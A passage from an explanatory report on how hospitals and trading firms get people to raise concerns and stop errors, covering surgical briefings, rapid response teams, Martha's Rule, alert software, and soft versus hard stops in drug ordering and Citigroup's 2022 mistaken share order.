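The surgeon later told every student to cut without burning. Students counted as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. Of the encouraged students, 23 of 28 (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of 27 discouraged students (30%).

A few sentences from the surgeon therefore made a difference of 52 percentage points, far more than the workshop or the computer practice. But the trial had no group with a neutral surgeon, so it can't separate the benefit of encouragement from the harm of discouragement. A hospital whose surgeons are already civil might gain little by giving them a script. The students were also beginners who had just learned the rule the surgeon told them to break, and real disputes are seldom so clear.

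*Power and conflict* (Friedman, Hayter and Everett, 2015) made a similar comparison with trainee anaesthetists in a simulated airway emergency. A senior colleague following a script made wrong decisions in either a hierarchical or an inclusive style, and the style had no significant effect on the trainees' challenges. Perhaps tone matters less to trainee doctors than to less experienced students, or matters less to anyone in an emergency.

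Changing how the senior surgeon behaves still looks like the better option, because one surgeon's manner affects everybody in the room and produced the only large effect in these trials. But the case rests heavily on a single experiment with students. Both experiments also tested only wrong decisions by the senior. Encouraging people to speak up may bring more mistaken objections as well as more sound ones, and an experiment would have to include some correct orders to test this.

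### Asking for concerns before the first cut

A procedure can set aside time for people to raise concerns, so that nobody has to interrupt. Teams using the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist pause before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm aloud who the patient is, which operation is planned and where on the body it will take place. Before the first cut, team members introduce themselves by name and role. The surgeon describes the critical steps and the likely blood loss, and the anaesthetist and nurses state any concerns. At the end, a nurse confirms aloud that the team has accounted for every instrument, sponge and needle.

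*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients before and after the researchers introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) made the same comparison using the records of 101 hospitals, after the province began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of the checklist.

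| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Deaths nearly halved in the eight hospitals but fell only slightly in Ontario, where the change was not statistically significant. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the checklist may have saved some lives there, but any reduction was much smaller than in the eight hospitals.

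Ontario's teams may not have really used the checklist, as Lucian Leape, a surgeon and leading researcher on medical error, argued in an editorial published with the study. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but a team can tick the boxes without anyone pausing to listen. The eight hospitals had joined a research project that helped them introduce the checklist, while Ontario had no standard programme of team training. Ontario's patients also had a lower risk of dying to begin with, so there were fewer deaths to prevent.

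The earlier study may also have overstated the checklist's benefit. It compared results at eight hospitals before and after the checklist was introduced, without a comparison group, so any other improvement over the same months would have counted as the checklist's effect. Staff also knew that researchers were watching. Neither study recorded what people said during the pauses. If the checklist did save lives, it may have done so more through timely reminders about antibiotics than through nurses' objections.

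### Asking again during the operation

Timm-Holzer, Tschan and colleagues (2023) point out in *No signs of check-list fatigue* that a checklist completed before the first cut can't deal with what happens later. Swiss researchers therefore devised the StOP? protocol, a briefing for the middle of an operation. At a natural break, the surgeon gathers the team, explains the current status, the next objectives and the problems that may arise, and then invites questions and concerns. This usually takes 30 to 90 seconds. The protocol combines a fixed procedure with a change in the senior's behaviour, because the surgeon has to invite the team to speak.

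*Effects of structured intraoperative briefings on patient outcomes* (Tschan, Keller and colleagues, 2021) followed 8,256 patients at four Swiss hospitals over nine months without the briefing and nine months with it. All four hospitals already used the WHO checklist. The rate of surgical wound infections, which the researchers had chosen as their main outcome, barely changed, from 9.8% to 9.6%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.1%, and unplanned repeat operations from 6.4% to 4.8%.

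The fall in deaths is encouraging but uncertain. It amounts to roughly 20 deaths among nearly 4,000 operations, mortality was a secondary outcome, and the study was another before-and-after comparison. Scrub technicians confirmed that a briefing had taken place in only 61% of the operations in the second period, partly because some reports were missing.

For *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, Tschan, Timm-Holzer and colleagues (2026) surveyed team members at 371 operations in three of the hospitals. The questionnaire asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far they could have raised issues at any time without hesitating. With the briefing, the average rating rose by about a third of a point among scrub technicians, anaesthesia staff and circulating nurses, but did not change among trainee surgeons. All these groups had started at around 6 out of 7, so there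 was little room for improvement. The study did not count the concerns people actually raised.

A randomised trial would give firmer evidence of the effect on patients. *StOP?* (Keller, Tschan and colleagues, 2022) is the published plan for one, and CenterWatch's registry listing, *STOP?*, gave April 2026 as the trial's estimated completion date.

### When the doctor hears the objection and says no

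All of these methods are meant to get staff to voice their concerns, but a voiced concern can still be overruled. At a 691-bed hospital in New Jersey, a cardiologist prescribed dofetilide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, to a patient whose heart tracing showed that the drug would be dangerous. Nurses and pharmacists objected forcefully, but the cardiologist insisted. The patient received the drug and developed a life-threatening rhythm.

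*Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (Sur, Besa and colleagues, 2025) describes what the hospital did next. Its review concluded that the root cause was that nurses had no precise way to escalate a concern in real time. The hospital drew up a list of people whom bedside staff could reach immediately if they believed a doctor's actions might harm a patient. The list extends beyond the doctor and the nurse's own supervisor to senior medical managers. The people on it have the authority to settle a dispute, unlike the emergency teams that nurses call to treat a deteriorating patient.

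This fills a gap in the cockpit's two-challenge rule, which does not clearly cover a captain who listens to a challenge and rejects it. The nurse takes the dispute to someone who can override the doctor, and does not have to take over the patient's treatment. But a list of people to call does not settle what to do by default if none of them answers.

About a year after introducing the pathway, the hospital surveyed its nursing staff, and 128 of roughly 1,400 gave usable answers. Of these, 89 had worried that a doctor's actions could harm a patient, and 48 of the 89 had hesitated because they did not know whom to contact next. Even staff with more than eight years at the hospital reported this problem, which is much easier to fix than fear of speaking up.

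The pathway had not fully solved the problem. Nearly half of respondents were unsure how to use the pathway, and fewer than half agreed that it had made them more confident about reporting concerns. The copies displayed at nursing stations left out the phone numbers, which only supervisors carried.

Thirty-four people, about a quarter of those who answered the survey, said they had already used the pathway. But users were probably more likely to respond. If every user replied, only about 2% of staff had used it. Sur and colleagues acknowledge that they had no record of use, so they can't say how often anyone called, who answered, or whether any orders changed.

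### What people say they would do

Most research on speaking up in health care measures only the first of the four levels of evidence, whether somebody raised a concern. Simulations have difficulty reaching the second level because the senior's response is scripted. In the Alberta trial's second test, for example, the doctor gave way at the third challenge because the researchers had scripted it. Omura, Maguire and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of assertiveness communication training programs for healthcare professionals and students*, judged such training effective for nurses and medical trainees, but none of the studies they reviewed had examined its direct effect on patients.

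Much of the research measures speaking up without observing it. Lainidi and colleagues reviewed 76 studies of voice and silence among 122,009 health workers and found that the field relies heavily on one-time, self-report questionnaires. Some ask what people would do in a hypothetical case. In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous* (2014), Schwappach and Gehring gave 1,013 cancer nurses and doctors short written descriptions of colleagues' errors. Depending on the details, between 74% and 96% said they would speak up to a supervisor who had failed to check a prescription.

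Such answers are weak evidence of behaviour because the questionnaire removes most of the reasons for silence. The error is stated in the question, so nobody can overlook it as the Alberta students overlooked the rubbish bin. Respondents have time to think, don't have to face an irritated superior, and know which answer a good nurse or doctor should give. In the surgical simulation, most of the discouraged students cut when the surgeon told them to, and it seems unlikely that 70% of them would have predicted on a form that they would do so.

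Self-ratings have a similar problem when researchers use them to judge training. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* (Hur, Choi and Jung, 2025) compared virtual-reality practice with ordinary lessons for 36 new nurses in South Korea, without assigning them at random. The nurses rated how clearly they themselves communicated, using a scale designed for outside observers. Attitudes to working with doctors improved more in the virtual-reality group. Six weeks later, the two groups reported similar numbers of mistakes and near misses. That comparison is hard to interpret, because training that makes nurses quicker to notice mistakes could raise the number they report.

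## Calling for help when a hospital patient deteriorates

Ward nurses spend more time at the bedside than doctors, so they are often the first to notice a patient getting worse. A *rapid response system* lets them call an emergency team without having to persuade the patient's own doctor first.

The system depends on patients showing signs of trouble before they collapse. Vital signs typically change in the 24 hours before a cardiac arrest, according to *Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System to Decrease Clinical Deterioration*. A hospital can act on those changes in four steps:

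1. Ward staff regularly measure the patient's vital signs, such as pulse and breathing rate.
2. They compare the results with a list of calling criteria.
3. If the patient meets any criterion, any member of staff may call the team.
4. The team comes to the bedside, starts treatment and decides whether the patient needs intensive care.

Criteria vary between hospitals. In the largest trial of the system, staff could call if a patient met any of these:

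- a threatened airway
- fewer than 5 or more than 36 breaths a minute
- a pulse below 40 or above 140
- systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) below 90
- a marked drop in consciousness, or repeated or prolonged seizures
- serious worry among the staff for any other reason

The last criterion lets a nurse call because a patient looks wrong, without waiting for a measurement to confirm it. Many hospitals also combine the measurements into an *early warning score* and call for help when the total is high. The UK's National Early Warning Score covers breathing rate, blood oxygen, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and consciousness.

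*Emergency critical care*, a 2024 review, describes typical teams as a mix of critical care doctors and nurses with physiotherapists or respiratory therapists. In a Portuguese study it cites, the team usually stayed for about 35 minutes, and the most common treatments were fluids and breathing support through a mask.

The team has to come when called, but unless someone calls, the patient stays on the ward under the same care, a default that turned out to matter a great deal.

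### The MERIT trial

The MERIT study investigators (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a rapid response system and 11 to carry on as usual. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated*, describe how the trial worked. After two months of baseline measurements, the hospitals introducing the system spent four months teaching staff when and how to call, using lectures, videotapes and booklets. Staff carried the criteria on their identity badges. Each response team had to include at least one doctor and one nurse from the emergency department or intensive care. The researchers then counted events for six months.

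| Per 1,000 admissions | Usual care | Rapid response system |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Main outcome: any of the three events below | 5.86 | 5.31 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |

Calls nearly tripled, but no difference in patient outcomes was statistically significant. Even with the new system, staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. They also did not call it for most of the patients who went on to have a cardiac arrest, according to the US health agency summary *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (AHRQ PSNet, 2010).

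MERIT therefore tested whether hospitals do better after they set up a team and teach staff to call it. It was a poor test of whether the team helps the patients it reaches. If the team prevented a third of the bad outcomes among those patients, but reached only 30% of the patients who would otherwise have one, bad outcomes across the hospital would fall by 10%. The main outcome was 9% lower in the hospitals with the system, but a difference of that size could easily have been due to chance.

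The trial was also too small. Its designers had calculated that 18 hospitals could detect a 30% reduction in the main outcome, but fewer events occurred than they expected, and the hospitals differed more from one another. They later estimated that it would have needed more than 100 hospitals. The result therefore does not rule out a worthwhile benefit, though it counts against any claim that a few months of teaching will greatly improve a hospital's outcomes.

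The choice of outcome may also have hidden some benefit. The trial counted every unplanned admission to intensive care as a failure, and these admissions were by far the most common of the three events. But a team that spots a dangerously ill patient in time may send them to intensive care.

The two groups of hospitals may also have been more alike than the researchers intended. According to *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, the control hospitals agreed to run their cardiac arrest teams as before, and nobody publicised the study there. But Chrysochoou and Gunn suggest that staff could have picked up the idea from medical journals, or that the existing arrest teams already did much of the same work. In the two groups combined, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell between the baseline and the study period. If the trial had followed only the hospitals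 with the new system, the medical emergency team would probably have received credit for an improvement that was also happening elsewhere.

Hospitals kept or introduced medical emergency teams without waiting for a better trial. *Introduction of Medical Emergency Teams in Australia and New Zealand* reports that all 12 hospitals assigned to have a team still had one in 2007, and five of the 11 control hospitals had introduced one by 2005.

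### What later research adds

More preparation may lead to more calls. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes one hospital that prepared for 12 months, compared with four months in MERIT. The hospital recorded 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, more than five times MERIT's rate, and fewer patients died in the long term after it introduced the team. However, surgical patients at one hospital are a narrow group, and the two call rates are not strictly comparable because MERIT's covered all admissions.

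The wider literature has become more favourable to rapid response systems since 2005. *Exploring modifications to rapid response systems in Norwegian hospital units* (2025) finds increasing evidence that the systems reduce cardiac arrests and deaths in hospital, while their effects on length of stay, intensive care admissions and costs remain uncertain. The studies are hard to combine because hospitals differ in their criteria, teams and what they record, as *Integrating rapid response systems and patient centered goals of care discussions* (2026) also notes. Combining them also does not remove the weakness of simple before-and-after comparisons.

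Team make-up seems to matter less than whether people use the team. A systematic review cited in *Emergency critical care* found no relationship between who was on the team and how patients fared. The best results came from mature, dedicated teams in hospitals where calling was mandatory once a patient met the criteria. Like the two-challenge rule in the cockpit, a mandatory call lets a junior follow a rule instead of having to justify a personal judgement. The review's finding is only an association, though, and hospitals that enforce such a rule may be better run in other ways.

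### Martha's Rule

Families, as well as staff, can notice when a patient is getting worse. Martha Mills was 13 when she fell off her bike and injured her pancreas. She developed sepsis in hospital and died in 2021. Her family had raised concerns about her condition, but the hospital had not responded to them (NHS England, 2026). In 2022 a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

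Her parents, Merope and Paul, campaigned for a way to go over the heads of the team treating a patient. NHS England, which runs the health service there, began introducing *Martha's Rule* in 2024. It has three parts:

- Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse, and act on the answers.
- Any member of staff who is worried about a deteriorating patient, and is not getting a response, can ask a different team for a review.
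- Patients, families and carers can ask for the same review, and the hospital has to advertise how.

Like the surgical briefings, the first part involves asking for concerns instead of waiting for people to raise them. The second part gives staff a way to escalate a concern that the patient's doctors have heard but done nothing about, a situation MERIT's criteria did not address.

NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026. Reviewers classed about a third of them as related to acute deterioration.

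| Who called | Calls | Related to acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 32% |

Staff calls were twice as likely as family calls to concern acute deterioration, but families made so many more calls that they identified more than twice as many deteriorating patients (2,814 against 1,153). A hospital that accepted calls only from staff would have lost most of the calls that identified deterioration, and an even larger share of those about children. Of the 323 deterioration calls about patients aged 18 or under, families made 280, staff made 43 and the patients themselves made none.

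Of the remaining 9,145 calls, more than a third raised some other clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a problem with medication, and a similar number were about communication. The volume of calls is modest. The 216 sites that reported in March 2026 received 1,180 calls, an average of between five and six each.

What followed the 4,336 deterioration calls varied:

- In 1,832 cases (42%), the reviewers gave advice and changed nothing.
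- In 1,930 (45%), they changed the treatment on the ward, for example by ordering tests, fluids or antibiotics.
- In 574 (13%), they transferred the patient or brought in specialists. Of these, 200 were transfers to intensive care or a high-dependency unit.

Calls have continued to rise since then, reaching a monthly record of 1,678 in July 2026 and bringing the total to more than 19,000, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). The government extended the rule to all maternity services in June, as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026) announced. Accident and emergency departments are due to follow by March 2028, after a pilot in seven hospital trusts that received 69 calls in about six months and needed no extra clinical staff.

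### Why the calls do not give a number of lives saved

BMJ's *Martha's rule* reported NHS England's figures up to December 2025. Its headline referred to 446 "lifesaving interventions", but the article called them "potentially lifesaving". These were transfers to enhanced levels of care. The matching category in the March 2026 figures is broad. Its 574 cases include 203 referrals to specialists or transfers to specialist wards, and 78 outcomes recorded only as "other".

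Even the number of patients transferred to intensive care after a call doesn't show how many lives the calls saved. Suppose 30% of the 200 patients who went to intensive or high-dependency care after a call would have died without it. If the calls reduced that risk to 15%, they saved 30 lives. If they reduced it to 28%, they saved four. If the ward team would have moved the same patients an hour later with the same results, the calls saved nobody. The official count would be 200 in all three cases because it records what happened after the calls, not what would have happened without them.

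MERIT counted unplanned intensive care admissions as failures, while reports on Martha's Rule treat similar transfers as successes. Either interpretation can be right for a particular patient, so researchers also need to know whether fewer patients died or suffered lasting harm.

A comparison with early warning scores looks more persuasive. Between June 2025 and March 2026, hospitals recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls. In 81% of these cases, the score was too low to trigger a review, yet 69% of these patients then had their treatment changed or were transferred. NHS England concludes that the rule is finding patients whom the score would not have identified.

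That seems right for some patients, but it does not mean the score misses 81% of people who deteriorate. When a score is high enough, staff should already have called for help, so the family has less reason to call. Martha's Rule calls will therefore tend to involve patients with low scores, even if the score works well overall. NHS England cautions that it did not collect the data for statistical comparisons between the two.

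Most sites started reporting in September 2024 and about 70 more joined from August 2025, so the later sites could have served as a comparison group. But the early sites had opted in and may already have differed from the rest, a problem that assigning start dates at random would have addressed. A three-year national research programme began in July 2026 to find out how hospitals are using the rule and which ways of running it work best.

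### Software that raises the alarm

MERIT's main weakness was that people did not call. As one remedy, *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes of in-hospital patients?* suggested assessing patients more often or monitoring them with better equipment. Electronic records make a version of this easy, since software can recalculate every patient's risk throughout the day and send an alert without anyone having to decide to call.

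*Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, which examined the updated UK score at one hospital, notes that when staff calculated scores on paper, they often held back alerts, rightly or wrongly. Software sends all of them. The study found that these alerts compete for clinicians' attention, particularly when several arrive in quick succession.

At Kaiser Permanente, a large US health care provider, specially trained nurses remotely reviewed the software's alerts before they reached the ward. The programme, which Escobar and colleagues evaluated in 2020, uses an algorithm that considers laboratory results and other illnesses as well as vital signs. The NEWS2 study reports that the chosen threshold produced only 2.8 alerts per 100 patients a day, which is less than one a day on a 30-bed ward. Among patients whom the algorithm identified as at risk, fewer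 died within 30 days with the programme in place. The nurses' review was part of a larger package of changes that was evaluated as a whole, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the algorithm and how much from the nurses.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) describes a model at Stanford Hospital that uses 31 clinical measures to update each patient's risk score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. When the score reaches 65, the patient's nurse and doctor both directly receive an alert with instructions to meet and work through a checklist. In an earlier test at this threshold, about four in five alerts were false, and the model missed about four in five of the patients who went on to need emergency care.

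### A warning drawn from nurses' notes

Nurses notice things that vital signs do not capture. A system called CONCERN looks for signs of worry in how nurses keep their records. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains that a worried nurse watches a patient more closely and writes more in the record, for instance by adding comments to a chart of vital signs. Colleagues rarely read these comments. On a paper chart the nurse could have circled a number in red, but electronic records offer nothing as visible.

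CONCERN uses machine learning to find charting patterns that tend to come before a decline, and shows the resulting risk to the patient's doctors and nurses. The risk display can alert them to a concern that a nurse has recorded but never voiced. However, a nurse with too many patients may have no time to write extra notes, so the warning could be weakest on the busiest shifts.

The trial's published plan, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, set out a year-long study at two sites. It randomised groups of patients rather than individuals, because a care team cannot easily use the warnings for one patient and ignore them for the next. The outcomes included deaths in hospital, cardiac arrests, length of stay and unexpected transfers to intensive care. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and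 nurse concern features* (2026) describes the outcomes of a recent trial of the approach as positive.

The 2026 paper also tested whether adding nurses' charting patterns to the usual clinical data helps predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. It scored its models from 0 to 1, where a high score requires catching most cases with few false alarms. Clinical data alone scored 0.16, charting patterns alone 0.19, and the two together 0.25. Nurses' behaviour evidently contains information that the clinical measurements do not. But 0.25 is still low, the same score as a model that caught a quarter of the cases and was right in a quarter of its alerts.

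### Who receives the alert

Because these predictions are so uncertain, a hospital has to decide who will deal with the false alarms. Alerts like Stanford's tend to arrive while the recipient is attending to another patient. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the plan for a study of a similar alert at a 605-bed US hospital, describes how the staff there work. Each team of doctors looks after 12 patients on average and up to 20. The doctors spend most of the day walking between units and read records on mobile devices, while nurses mostly stay on one unit with a computer on wheels.

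A remote nurse whose job is to review alerts can do so without leaving a patient's bedside. Suppose the software produces 100 alerts, 20 of them real, and the nurse passes on 18 of the real ones and 20 of the false ones. The ward then gets 38 calls instead of 100, and nearly half of them are real instead of a fifth. Ward staff have more reason to take each call seriously, and the nurse can explain the concern and ask what they plan to do about it.

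The drawback in this example is that alerts for two deteriorating patients never reach the ward. The remote nurse has to judge from the record without seeing the patient, and the review takes time. The hospital can also overload the nurse by setting the threshold too low or assigning too many wards. Sending alerts directly to the patient's own nurse and doctor avoids the delay and uses their knowledge of the patient. This may be the better choice when alerts are rare and usually right.

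A hospital could compare the two designs by running the same algorithm at the same threshold on every ward and randomly assigning some wards to have a remote nurse screen their alerts first. Besides deaths, it would need to record how long each alert went unanswered and what happened to the patients whose alerts the nurse dismissed.

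## Dismissible warnings and hard blocks: a drug order and a share order

An alert about a deteriorating patient has no effect until somebody acts on it. Prescribing software can block a doctor's order as well as warn about it, because the order passes through the software on its way to the pharmacy. Trading software similarly handles a trader's orders before they reach the stock exchange.

Designers of drug-ordering and share-trading systems have to choose between warnings that users can dismiss (soft stops) and blocks (hard stops). People may dismiss a soft stop out of habit, while a hard stop can delay a correct order that somebody needs urgently. Hard stops caused such delays in a hospital trial in Philadelphia, and a mistaken share order in London shows how expensive a dismissed warning can be.

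### How often doctors dismiss drug warnings

Many prescribing alerts concern interactions, in which one drug changes the effect of another. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a smaller review, found that physicians overrode 90% of them and that the rate was high even after hospitals had adjusted their software to show far fewer alerts.

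Overriding an alert is often the right decision, for instance when the patient needs both drugs and the doctor is already watching for side effects. The important question is how many overrides are mistakes, and the evidence on that is poor. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%, which is too wide for a hospital to know what to expect from its own doctors. The reasons clinicians enter are not much help either, since the most common ones are along the lines of "Will monitor".

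Doctors do sometimes monitor patients after a warning. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* examined warnings about drugs that can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. Within a week of the alert, 92% of patients on a geriatric ward and 81% of orthopaedic patients had received a heart tracing or a change of treatment. Doctors changed the drug for only three of 154 patients, but all three had seriously abnormal tracings taken after the alert. Counting only changed prescriptions would have made it look as if doctors ignored 98% of these warnings. Even so, many of the other patients were taking drugs that had a safer alternative.

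It is harder to show that interaction alerts prevent injuries. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined seven randomised trials and one other controlled study, with 43,413 patients. The alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce the drug reactions they were meant to prevent. The results are compatible with anything from a 44% reduction in the odds of a reaction to a 34% increase.

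One reason may be that most of the flagged combinations harm nobody. In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues compared five Australian hospitals that introduced electronic records, two with interaction alerts and three without. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patients' charts and found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200 (0.5%) had harmed the patient. The alerts made no significant difference to the number of harms or clinically relevant interactions.

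### The Philadelphia trial

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, called this "one of the very, very few" drug interactions known to matter, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. The combination therefore seemed an especially strong candidate for a hard block.

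In August 2006, Strom and colleagues began a randomised trial at two of the university's hospitals, and they published it in 2010. They assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, almost all resident doctors, to two groups. For one group, the software blocked an order for either drug if the patient was already on the other. Clinicians in the control group instead got a phone call from a pharmacist warning of the bleeding risk, which was the hospitals' normal practice.

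The researchers called the block a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could still get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*). Clinicians used the pneumonia exception only seven times. The trial counted a success whenever a clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

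| | Block | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that met the alert criteria | 194 | 148 |
| Not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57%) | 20 (14%) |

The block was about four times as effective as the phone call at changing prescribing. Its effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though a gap between the groups remained.

The researchers also looked each month for patients whom the block had deprived of a drug they needed. They found four:

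- One patient waited three days for the antibiotic.
- A critically ill patient did not receive the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
- One patient waited a day for warfarin.
- Another waited three days for warfarin.

None of the four appears to have suffered an infection or a clot as a result, but the university's ethics board judged the delays serious enough to end the trial in February 2007, after about six months. The board had at first hesitated to approve the trial because it was so sure the block would work that withholding it from half the clinicians seemed unethical.

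The wording of the block may have contributed to the delays. It directed anyone with an urgent need for the antibiotic to the pharmacy, but the only option it gave a clinician ordering warfarin was to stop the antibiotic. Two of the four delays involved warfarin.

It's hard to judge whether the board was right to stop the trial. Of the 52 patients affected by the block, one in 13 had a delay or omission that worried the researchers, which is a lot. But nobody counted the bleeds that the block prevented, and Strom and Schinnar accept that its benefits may or may not have outweighed its harms. The trial's main measure can't settle this, because giving up on a drug that the patient needed counted as a success.

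### The $444 billion share order

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reconstructed what happened next in its *Final Notice* (2024). The trader typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box, which instructed the software to sell 58 million units of a share index, each worth more than $7,600. The software created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks.

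The trader checked the size of the basket, but in only one field. A price feed was down that morning, and the software had substituted −1 for the price of the index. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then showed 711 warnings in a single list. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of large financial firms, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. Only 18 lines were visible at a time, so reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and clicked the first without scrolling down.

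One soft warning concerned the total value of the basket, but because of the missing price data, it showed only that the software could not find the value. Another box then showed the total for the orders that the hard blocks had not stopped, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intended sale | – | $58 million |
| Basket entered | 349 | $444 billion |
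| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended while the sale was running | 242 | $163 billion |
| Actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup lost $48 million, and would have lost far more if the trader had chosen to sell everything at once. The algorithm was designed to spread the orders over the rest of the day, so it sold less than 1% of what it received. The sale ran for just under 14 minutes, from 08:56:40 to 09:10:30. Within the first five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK was more than 4% below its previous close.

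The trader, rather than an alarm, stopped the order. At 09:07 the trader looked at a separate screen that showed the desk's exposure to the market. It should have shown a positive position of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader then found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order.

Two teams could have caught it sooner. The first usually monitored clients' orders, but at 08:48 it had taken over monitoring the bank's own orders from staff who were on leave. It received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them. Its staff were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching newswires for the cause. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the first about the problem 20 minutes after the trader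 had cancelled the order. Nobody replied, and the second team followed up four hours later.

The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in total. Both fines included a 30% discount for settling early. The Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

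### When a hard stop does less harm

The choice between a dismissible warning and a hard block depends on how often the flagged orders are wrong, which errors people catch when they can dismiss the warning, and how much harm a delay would do. Neither case proves that one kind of stop is better in general.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 orders that trigger a warning, 50 are wrong. With a soft stop, if users dismiss 90% of the warnings regardless of whether the order is right, 45 of the wrong orders go through. A hard stop catches all 50, but it also holds up the 950 correct orders until somebody approves them. If the delay is long enough to do harm in 10% of those cases, the hard stop causes 95 harmful delays.

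Let *H* be the average harm from a wrong order and *D* the average harm from a harmful delay. The soft stop causes 45 × *H* of harm and the hard stop causes 95 × *D*. The hard stop does less harm if a wrong order is more than 95/45, or about 2.1, times as bad as a harmful delay. This assumes that users who heed a soft warning about a right order find an equally good alternative.

More generally, let *w* be the share of flagged orders that are wrong, *m* the share of those wrong orders that users push through a soft stop, and *d* the share of right orders that a hard stop harmfully delays. The hard stop does less harm when:

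*H*/*D* > *d*(1 − *w*) / (*m* × *w*)

The table keeps the override rate at 90% and *d* at 10%, and varies the rest.

| Flagged orders | Wrong orders that pass a soft stop | Right orders that a hard stop harmfully delays | A hard stop is better if *H*/*D* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong, users dismiss blindly | 45 | 95 | 2.1 |
| 5% wrong, users catch four in five errors | 10 | 95 | 9.5 |
| 0.5% wrong, users dismiss blindly | 4.5 | 99.5 | 22 |
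| 90% wrong, users dismiss blindly | 810 | 10 | 0.01 |

The top two rows have the same override rate but lead to very different conclusions about the soft stop. In the second row, users dismiss 890 warnings about right orders and only ten about wrong ones, so the soft stop works even though they override nine warnings in ten. A hospital that knows only its override rate can't tell which of the two rows it resembles.

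Most drug interaction alerts probably belong near the third row, since only 0.5% of the potential interactions in the Australian study hurt anyone. A share basket worth hundreds of billions of dollars belongs in the last row, because almost nobody places such an order on purpose and a genuine one can wait for a phone call.

In practice, some orders also get past hard stops. In Philadelphia, clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes of 43% of the blocks, some with good reason. If 20 of the 50 wrong orders in the top row got past the hard stop, it would prevent only 25 more errors than the soft stop, and the ratio needed to justify it would rise from 2.1 to 3.8.

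Strom told HCPLive, a medical news site, that doctors' software should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously", and gave the example of prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

### What to block, and who can lift the block

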